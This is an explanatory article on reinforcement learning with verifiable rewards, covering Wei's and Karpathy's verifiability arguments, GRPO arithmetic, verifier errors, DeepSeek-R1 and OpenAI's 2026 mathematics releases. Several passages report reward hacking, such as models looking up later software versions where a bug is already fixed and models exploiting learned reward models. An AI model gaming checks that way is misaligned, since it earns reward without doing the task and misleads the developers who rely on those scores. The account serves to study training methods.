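# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and the uneven order of AI capability gains

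## Checkable tasks and the claim that AI improves on them first

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI systems by having a computer program check each answer and making the kinds of answer that pass more likely. Since late 2024, developers have used it to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The method needs tasks that a program can check, which are plentiful in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles but scarce in essay-writing and most professional advice. Several researchers therefore predict that AI will improve fastest where success is easiest to check.

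### The basic terms

A language model is a program that predicts how text continues, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word of a message. It builds an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of making such a model, the developer runs a very large amount of text through it and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it predicts each next token better.

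*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore train language models further, and much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more frequent. For a language model, the reward is a number.

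An attempt, also called a rollout, is one complete answer or sequence of actions that a model produces for a task. A verifier is a program or procedure that decides, without human judgement, whether an attempt succeeded. An environment is a task together with the setting in which the model attempts it and the verifier that scores it. In an escape room, for example, the task is to get out, the setting is the furnished room, and the verifier is a door that opens only for the right solution.

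In programming, an environment is typically a copy of a software project at a point when some of its automated tests fail. The model must fix the bug using tools for editing and running the code, and the verifier then runs the tests. Barber and Denain, who collected the views of 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, also describe imitation websites, such as a copy of a holiday-rental site where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates.

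### One question and one essay

Before RLVR, developers usually took the reward from people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two requests show how the methods differ. One is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. (The answer is 47: 33 multiples of 3, plus 20 multiples of 5, minus the 6 that are both.) The other is to write an essay on whether a town should close its main street to cars.

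RLHF handles both requests the same way. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second neural network, the reward model, learned from rankings for about 33,000 requests to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

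Training a reward model on human rankings makes sense for the essay, because readers' preferences are about the only evidence of its quality. It makes less sense for the mathematics question. A contractor who does the sum will rank 47 first, but the reward model must then score answers to questions that no contractor has seen, usually from the text of the answer alone. Kim observes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking a competition problem without the correct answer is almost as hard as solving it. A neatly presented answer of 53, which counts 15, 30 and the other shared multiples twice, could well score above a terse 47.

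RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, who gave the method its name, define the reward for an answer y to a request x as

v(x, y) = α if y is correct, and 0 otherwise,

with α set to 10. For a school-type mathematics question their program takes the last number in the attempt and compares it with a stored answer. Here 47 earns 10 and 53 earns nothing, however well the model presents it. They also tried adding a reward model's score on top of the verifier's and found that this mostly brought in noise.

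An essay has no stored answer to check against, so a program can check only its surface features. Lambert and colleagues used roughly 30,000 training requests. Half were instructions with a constraint that a short program can test, such as a required format, and the other half were mathematics. Training on constraints teaches a model to follow them, but a verifier for "at least 500 words" would give full reward to 500 words of nonsense.

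*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this contrast by defining δ_u as the part of a task's uncertainty that comes from people's disagreement about the right response. The verifier gives a clean signal only when δ_u is zero. Above zero, the same response earns different rewards from different judges, and the noise in the reward grows in proportion to δ_u. The paper also proves that no deterministic verifier can be right across the whole task when δ_u is above zero. Intuitively, this is because a fixed program gives one verdict on the essay about the main street, while shopkeepers and cyclists give several.

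### A short history

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Stronger systems have long since replaced it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a demanding American school mathematics examination, compared with 12% for the company's previous model, GPT-4o. The same announcement showed an early sign of unevenness, as human judges preferred the preview version of o1 by a large margin on mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. OpenAI said little about the training tasks, which Barber and Denain describe as mathematics and coding problems with verifiable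 answers.

Two months later the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released its Tülu 3 models with their data and code, and introduced the term RLVR. Lambert and colleagues said the method simplified earlier work, some of which had already rewarded models for code that ran correctly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which described in detail how to train a model to produce long, self-correcting reasoning by rewarding correct final answers, without human examples of reasoning. By December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a year-end review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

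### Wei's claim

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this experience into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from the observation that solving a task and checking a solution can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku can take many attempts to solve but is quick to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any visitor can soon tell whether it works. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to solve, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum means doing the addition again. Some are harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

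The Instagram example is weaker than it looks, because a visitor who clicks through the site will not notice that it leaks passwords. The sudoku example is sound, because the work needed to solve a sudoku grows explosively with the size of the grid, while the work needed to check one grows modestly. It also has some experimental support. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models on both solving problems and checking solutions. Relative to their ability to solve each task, the models were best at checking sudoku, another standard logic puzzle with the same asymmetry, and two sets of mathematics problems. They were also generally better at checking the tasks that they were better at solving, so the two abilities are far from independent.

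Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", a rule he calls verifier's law. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that a developer who can check solutions can build a training environment, and that a model in a good environment can take a great many learning steps and learn a lot from each. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable.

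The first is objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees which solutions are good. This can be doubtful even in software. Alperen Keles, whose essay on the subject Wei recommends, asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. If they would not, whether a solution passes depends partly on the views of whoever wrote the tests.

The second property is speed, meaning that a check should take seconds. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that checks on software-engineering tasks took so long that the company did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them, and the model showed no great improvement over its predecessor there. DeepSeek treated this as a temporary engineering problem and proposed running the checks in parallel with training. The third property is scale, the ability to check many solutions at once, which a data centre can do with test suites but a panel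 of experts cannot.

Low noise means that the verdict closely matches the real quality of the solution. Verifiers can err by rejecting correct solutions or by accepting wrong ones. *Veritas* (2026), a study of software that writes verifiers automatically, compared the generated verifiers with the official ones for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI systems carry out by typing commands. The generated verifiers mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones. Accepting wrong solutions is more dangerous in training because it allows reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked robustness against reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment. One described models that look up later versions of a software project, in which someone has already fixed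 the bug.

The last property is a graded reward, which measures how good a solution is instead of only whether it passes. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks lack one, but says that averaging many pass-or-fail results produces a graded score.

Wei uses the sudoku, the essay and the diet as examples but does not score them. Applying his definitions to these and to a bug fix gives roughly the following.

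| Task | Objective truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | Under a second | Thousands at once | Yes: the rules settle it | Weak: count the rules a grid satisfies |
| Bug fix with tests | Mostly, if the tests capture the bug | Seconds to many minutes | Good, given enough computers | Middling: a bad fix can pass | Partial: share of tests passed |
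| Fact-checked essay | For the facts; not for the quality | Hours | Poor: needs skilled checkers | Poor | Partial: share of claims that hold |
| New diet | Largely: health is measurable | Years | Poor: each diet needs its own trial | Poor: people stray from diets | Yes: weight, illness, survival |

The diet scores well on two of the five properties but is still unusable as a training task, because nobody can run ten thousand ten-year trials. A very bad score on one property can therefore rule out a task despite good scores on others. Wei gives no weights for the properties and no unit of verifiability, so "proportional" is best read as "rises with".

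His evidence also needs some discounting. He points out that the field has solved most of the benchmarks it has proposed, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past ten years had the first four properties. But he remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, and if only checkable tasks become benchmarks, there are few uncheckable tasks in the record to compare them with. The rule is also limited to tasks that are possible to solve, and a task can be easy to check but too hard to learn through practice. A lock with a forty-digit combination takes a second to test, but practice won't help, because a learner that never succeeds gets no information about which attempts were better.

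### Making a task checkable in advance

Wei stresses that people can make tasks easier to check, relative to solving them, by doing some work beforehand. Reading someone else's program for errors is tedious, but once someone has written tests with ample coverage, a computer can check any number of programs. An answer key makes competition mathematics easier to check in the same way. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers, but obscure players still have to be looked up.

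Kim distinguishes problems that can be checked when the system is used from those that can be checked only during training. A programming task that comes with its tests is of the first kind. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by generating candidate solutions, scoring them, and building on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, and the only aim was to solve that problem. In competition mathematics, the answer key exists only during training. A user who brings a new question has no key, so the training is useful only if the skill carries over.

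Training tasks cost money to prepare, and Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at between $200 and $2,000. *Veritas* notes that most tasks people bring to AI systems in ordinary use come without a verifier.

### Karpathy's three conditions

In *Verifiability*, published that November, Karpathy (2025) reached a similar view by comparing AI with earlier computers. He argues that someone forecasting in the 1980s which jobs computers would change should have asked which tasks followed fixed rules that a programmer could write down, such as typing and bookkeeping. For neural networks, he thinks the better question is whether a task is verifiable, or how far an AI can "practice" it. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process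 can score each one.

Efficiency covers Wei's speed and scale, and an automatic score requires something like his objective truth. Resetting is the new criterion. A chess program can replay an opening a million times, but a diplomat cannot take back a threat and try a milder one on the same counterpart. Neither list mentions safety, which also matters. Driving a loaded lorry over a new bridge is a quick and reliable test of the bridge, but a dangerous one. Verifiability in the full sense is how quickly, cheaply, reliably and safely one can check success at a task.

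Karpathy expects AI to progress rapidly on verifiable tasks, possibly past the best human experts, and more slowly on creative work, strategic work, and tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. He thinks developers must rely on imitation for these slower tasks, or hope that skill carries over from others. Wei likewise predicts that some tasks will improve before others, leaving a "jagged edge of intelligence". According to Dubach's summary of Karpathy's later remarks in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy thinks almost everything will eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order, though the tasks laboratories choose to train on also matter.

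If AI improves first on the tasks that are easiest to verify, that could affect whether skills useful for misuse or skills useful for making AI safe arrive first. Neither Wei's essay nor Karpathy's discusses this. Breaking into computers is a skill that chiefly adds to what a malicious person could do without AI, which researchers call misuse uplift. It is easy to check because a break-in on a practice network either succeeds or fails, and the network resets afterwards. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, can be harder to check. For example, there is no answer key for whether a model will behave honestly in circumstances its developers never tried. But some misuse skills are also hard to check, since growing a dangerous virus is slow and testing it is unsafe, and some alignment problems do have a score that a program can compute.

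## How a round of training on checked answers works

Wei and Karpathy both assume that a model gets better at a task by attempting it many times while a program scores the attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to use those scores to improve the model's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a mathematics model from DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which became popular after the company used it to train R1.

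### One update, step by step

An update starts with a batch of questions. For each question the model writes a group of G attempts, often 8 or 16. It picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that its weights produce, so the attempts differ. A verifier gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then works out how each attempt did compared with its group:

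Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here m is the average of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, which is positive when the attempt's reward is above the group average.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, compares each attempt's reward with a prediction from a second neural network, which is trained to predict rewards. That network is about as large as the model itself, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. GRPO compares each reward with an average instead, but it has to sample many attempts at the same question to calculate that average.

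The program next adjusts the model's weights, written θ, so as to increase the quantity

J(θ) = average over questions of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ [ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ) Aᵢ) − β Dᵢₜ ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- nᵢ is the number of tokens in attempt i, and t counts through them.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the adjusted weights give to token t, divided by the probability that it had when the model wrote the attempt. It starts at 1 and rises as the token becomes more likely.
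- clip(ρᵢₜ) is ρᵢₜ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2.
- Dᵢₜ measures how far the token's probability has moved from its value in a reference copy of the model. If q is the reference probability divided by the adjusted one, then D = q − log q − 1, which is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise.
- β sets how heavily that movement counts against the update.

The last term keeps the model from drifting too far in one go. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and DeepSeek lowered it to 0.001 for R1. Some later recipes leave the term out, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does so to encourage exploration.

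### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose a small model makes eight attempts at the earlier question about multiples of 3 and 5, and two of them reach the right answer, 47. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the update shifts probability from the wrong attempts to the right ones. If the reward for a right answer were 10, as in Tülu 3, the advantages would be the same, because the average and the standard deviation would both be ten times as large.

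Clipping limits how far one update can go, which matters because eight attempts provide little evidence for a large change. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a right attempt had a probability of 0.50, raising it to 0.60 increases J, but raising it further adds nothing because clip(ρ) stays at 1.2. For a token in a wrong attempt with the same starting probability, lowering it below 0.40 adds nothing. Even so, DeepSeek set ε to 10 in one stage of training R1, so a token could become eleven times as likely before the limit applied. DeepSeek found that a tight limit cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while a very loose one could make training unstable.

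Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so the update makes a needless detour more likely if it appeared in a correct attempt, and makes the correct statement that there are 33 multiples of 3 less likely if it appeared in a wrong one. Over thousands of questions these errors mostly average out, because correct statements appear more often in attempts that succeed. *DeepSeekMath* also explored using a learned reward model to score each step of the reasoning. For R1's reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because models tend to learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

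A group in which all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, has no effect. Every reward equals the average, so there is nothing to push up or down. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the general case. If k of the G attempts are right, the first adjustment to the weights is

g = (√(k(G − k)) / G) × (S₊ − S₋)

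S₊ is the average direction of weight change that makes the right attempts more likely, and S₋ is the same for the wrong attempts. The factor in front is again the standard deviation. For a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four attempts are right, 0.433 when two are, 0.331 when one is, and 0 when none or all are. The formula holds for pass-or-fail rewards and leaves out the clipping and the D term.

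### Neither trivial nor hopeless

If the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The table gives this probability for several values of p and G.

| Success rate | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost all | almost all |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | almost all |
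| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts use computing time without changing the model. The same is true of very easy questions, since a model that succeeds 99% of the time produces a mixed group only 8% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems for which another team had recorded how often a model with 8 billion weights succeeded in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would have no effect, as would 17% of groups of 64.

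They also treat the problems that the model always or never solved, 11.2% of the set, as out of reach for any group size. That is too strong for the unsolved ones, since a model with a 1% chance of success would fail 64 times in a row about half the time. A problem would be out of reach in practice if its true success rate were zero, or as low as the chance of guessing the code to a forty-digit lock.

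Developers have several ways to avoid wasting attempts. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong and samples more questions to replace them. *Reasoning Curriculum* includes the same rule in its training formula, requiring the number of right attempts to be strictly between 0 and G. This takes extra sampling, about 3.5 times as much in a simulation by Bay and Yearick.

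Another remedy is to adjust the difficulty. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 programs that generate puzzles, each with a verifier and adjustable difficulty. In one experiment, a model with 3 billion weights learned to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving on to longer ones when its score passed 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster than a copy that practised on all lengths from the start, and it finished ahead even on the longest words. The result comes from one simple puzzle and one small model, but it agrees with the arithmetic.

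Researchers have also argued about the division by s, which makes rare successes count for more. With it, a group with one right attempt in eight produces 66% as much adjustment as an evenly split group. Without it, the figure is 44%. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO reached a 99% success rate on the hardest quarter of the questions and Dr. GRPO reached 88%, but the simulation replaced the language model with 6,000 separate adjustable probabilities. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared such choices in a real model with 8 billion weights and found that they performed about equally well.

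### The verifiers in use

For mathematics, the usual verifier compares the final answer, often given in a marked box, with a stored one. This check can reject a right answer written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened in one model's answers to 500 competition problems. Before training, 1.8% of the answers followed from correct reasoning but failed on format, compared with between 0.4% and 0.8% after training. The check can also accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is rarely right, but on a question with four options it is right a quarter of the time.

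Outside mathematics, the same answer can often be worded in many ways. Yin and colleagues therefore also used a small language model as a verifier, which compares the final answer with the reference. It gives 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it can't find a final answer. It handles more kinds of question than a fixed rule, but it can make errors that can't be traced to a written rule.

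Many recipes add a small reward for correct layout. DeepSeek gave layout the same weight as correctness in R1's early training. Stojanovski and colleagues gave it a fifth as much weight as correctness, and noted that rewards rise sharply at the start of training partly because the model is learning the layout. An early rise in a reward curve is therefore weak evidence of skill.

For code, the verifier runs the program on test cases. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded each program for the share of ten tests it passed. Partial credit makes mixed groups more common, because attempts that all fail can still pass different numbers of tests. But it also rewards programs that handle only the easy cases, and a program that always prints 0 gets some reward whenever 0 is the right output for one of the tests. Ten tests can also miss a fault that appears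 only on unusual input, and a test can reject good code over a detail that the task never specified, such as the name of a function.

Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle are stricter. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, so a lucky guess almost never passes. The weak point is translating the problem into that language. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A person who overlooks this can write a formal statement that is easier than the intended problem, or false. The checker will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, or the model will use up its attempts on a statement that can't be proved.

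Some verifiers test whether the model has reached a target state. A sudoku checker needs only the rules, not a stored answer. When the task takes place on a copy of a booking website, the verifier can check the site's database for the right reservation. But it may miss side effects, such as the model cancelling another customer's reservation. It may also accept only one end state when several would have satisfied the user.

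Whatever the verifier, training makes any kind of attempt that passes more common, so it tends to find these gaps and widen them.

### What a few wrong passes do

Errors that look small can dominate the reward on hard problems. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and that the verifier passes every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and all of them pass. Of the 9,900 wrong attempts, 198 pass. The verifier has therefore rewarded 298 attempts, and 198 of them, about two thirds, are wrong. If f is the rate of wrong passes and p the success rate, the wrong share of the rewarded attempts is

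f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

With the same verifier, only 2% of passed answers are wrong on a problem that the model solves half the time. To bring that share down to 10% on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the verifier could pass no more than about one in 900 wrong answers. Verifiers therefore need to be most accurate on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where there is most to learn. GRPO also magnifies each error on these problems. When only one attempt in a group of eight passes, its advantage is √7, or about +2.65, the highest value possible for a group of that size, even if its answer is wrong.

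How much harm this does depends on whether the errors are random. If every wrong answer has the same 2% chance of passing, a wrong answer earns 0.02 on average and a right one earns 1. Wrong answers still score below the average for all attempts, which is about 0.03, so training makes them rarer, though more slowly and erratically. The harm is much greater if the 2% consists of one kind of wrong answer that passes every time. That kind earns as much as a right answer and starts out twice as common, so training strengthens both without favoring the right one. A verifier's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without information about whether its mistakes repeat.

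Wrong rejections usually do less harm than wrong acceptances. A verifier that randomly rejects a tenth of the right answers lowers an apparent success rate of 1% to 0.9%, which only wastes some attempts. But if it always rejects a particular valid method, training will steer the model away from that method.

### The price of a verdict

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, trained models with 12 and 14 billion weights for 200 steps, mostly on mathematics. The training had mixed effects on other subjects. Each step used 512 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 1,638,400 attempts over a run. If matching one answer takes a hundredth of a second, a single processor core could check all of them in under five hours.

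If experts did the checking instead, at half an hour per attempt, they would need about 819,000 hours, or roughly 400 years of full-time work for one person. The delay would be as bad as the expense, because each step produces 8,192 attempts and the next step cannot start properly until their rewards are in. A thousand experts would need about four hours for each step, and 20 working weeks for a run that tests one idea on a fairly small model.

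Nobody trains models that way, so the comparison makes verifiers look somewhat better than they are. RLHF reward models score attempts at a cost closer to a program's, but their scores become less reliable as training moves the model away from the kinds of answers people ranked.

When checking answers takes almost no time, most of the training time goes to generating the attempts and updating the weights. Yin and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights for 60 steps of 1,024 attempts each, in about three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. Its score on the 500 competition problems rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. They used PPO with one attempt per question, so the approach does not depend on GRPO's groups. With a slow verifier, checking takes a larger share of the time, as DeepSeek found with software-engineering tasks.

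### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known public example began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it on mathematics, code and logic problems to produce a first version, R1-Zero, using only rewards for correct answers and formatting. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The success rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

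R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer, although the training did not reward length. The model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reasoning. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and length and accuracy both jumped.

DeepSeek presents this as reasoning learned without human demonstrations, which is accurate for the reinforcement-learning stage. But the company says its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It credits this material with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from. This mattered because a base model that never succeeded would have given the verifier nothing to reward.

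R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. The table gives each stage's success rate on the AIME, its rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces, and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Verifiers only | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
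| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand conversational solutions, from the base model | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Verifiers, plus a reward for staying in one language | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of the model's best attempts, mixed with other material | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | Verifiers for reasoning, reward models for general requests | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later expanded to cover R1, reports that the second round of imitation used about 800,000 examples. The stage with verifiers alone (Dev1 to Dev2) added 15 points on the AIME and fewer than 6 on AlpacaEval. The largest gain in open-ended quality came in the last stage, which added reward models. DeepSeek used them for only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

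### How gains grow with more training

According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), or 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. Developers have since used far more computation for this stage, and OpenAI reported a tenfold increase from o1 to its successor, o3. Any forecast of AI capabilities therefore depends partly on how much skill the extra computation adds.

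Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 more, and measured the share of attempts at the held-back problems that succeeded. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after computation C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 1, the model has made three quarters of its gain at three times C_mid and nine tenths at nine times C_mid.

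Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the measured success rate up to 100,000. Their recipe had the highest ceiling of those they compared, a 61% success rate, and some methods that led in short runs fell behind in long ones. Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The computers that generate attempts and those that update the weights produce slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these differences distort the ratio ρ in the GRPO formula.

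Later work has proposed a simpler rule, in which the success rate rises by a fixed amount each time the computation doubles. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported this pattern for training scores when it released its model Muse Spark in April 2026. They fitted both this rule and the S-curve to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350, which brought the total computation to nearly twice as much. The two curves were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the fixed-gain rule, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicts.

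Both rules imply that further gains require steeply increasing amounts of computation. In the mathematics-only run, the fitted slope is about four percentage points on the 2024 AIME for each doubling of computation. The model had reached 33% by step 200, so if the rule held, reaching 50% would take about 20 times as much computation. Forecasts were less reliable outside mathematics. For the same run's score on a coding test, the fitted S-curve had a ceiling of 100% and a halfway point beyond a million GPU-hours, which means the data contained almost no information about the ceiling.

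Cheng and colleagues explain the flattening with their own model, in which training mainly changes how often a system uses each of the strategies it already has. Once the system nearly always picks a sound strategy, training has little left to improve. To look for this effect, they used another language model to sort attempts at 240 questions by strategy. For one programming question, the untrained model's 16 attempts used three strategies, and after training all 16 used the same one. Across all the questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's attempts followed a strategy that the untrained model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, and others may have been too rare to show up in 16 tries.

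The ceilings are also specific to particular sets of tasks. Khatri and colleagues added computation by training their models repeatedly on the same problems, and their formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data. In their experiments, a larger model reached a higher ceiling. Laboratories add new checkable tasks by buying environments, but the experiments did not test whether a steady supply of such tasks would raise the ceiling too.

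## How uneven the measured gains are

If Wei and Karpathy are right, AI systems should have improved much faster on work that a program can check than on work that people have to judge. The first sign of such a gap came in 2024, when OpenAI's preference tests for o1 showed gains that did not extend to personal writing. By late 2026 the gains in mathematics were obvious. The evidence about other kinds of work is thinner and harder to interpret.

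### From school problems to open ones

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI were delighted when a model scored 55% on a set of simple word problems. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same test. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, the company's best model easily handled that test in 2023 and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Mint attributes part of this rise to mathematics having right and wrong answers. But verifiers can't fully explain these early gains, which came before developers built reasoning models with RLVR.

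In 2026 OpenAI's models began producing results on problems that no mathematician had solved. In May the company shared a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten results, each of which settled or substantially advanced a long-standing problem. Finding all the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to a company estimate quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model then formalized the arguments in Lean, a proof checker.

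On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had widened its tests to open problems because scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show further progress.

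### Checked and unchecked proofs

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems it reported on, and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems attempted. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a guess-and-check search might find. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public reasoning product.

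The manuscripts that come with a proof in Lean deserve more trust than those that don't. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with one, or 34% of the 372. The two figures may count different things, since one problem can have several manuscripts. On either count, most of the release depends on human readers to check it.

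The most striking result has a Lean proof and concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude them only from thin regions at the edges of the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and those regions narrow as the imaginary part grows. The 199-page manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake in translating the claim into Lean. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

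Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and, with it, a construction that the other two used. All three came from a cluster without Lean proofs, according to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Errors can spread through the collection because some manuscripts rely on others. For example, the 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new and unconfirmed results from the same release.

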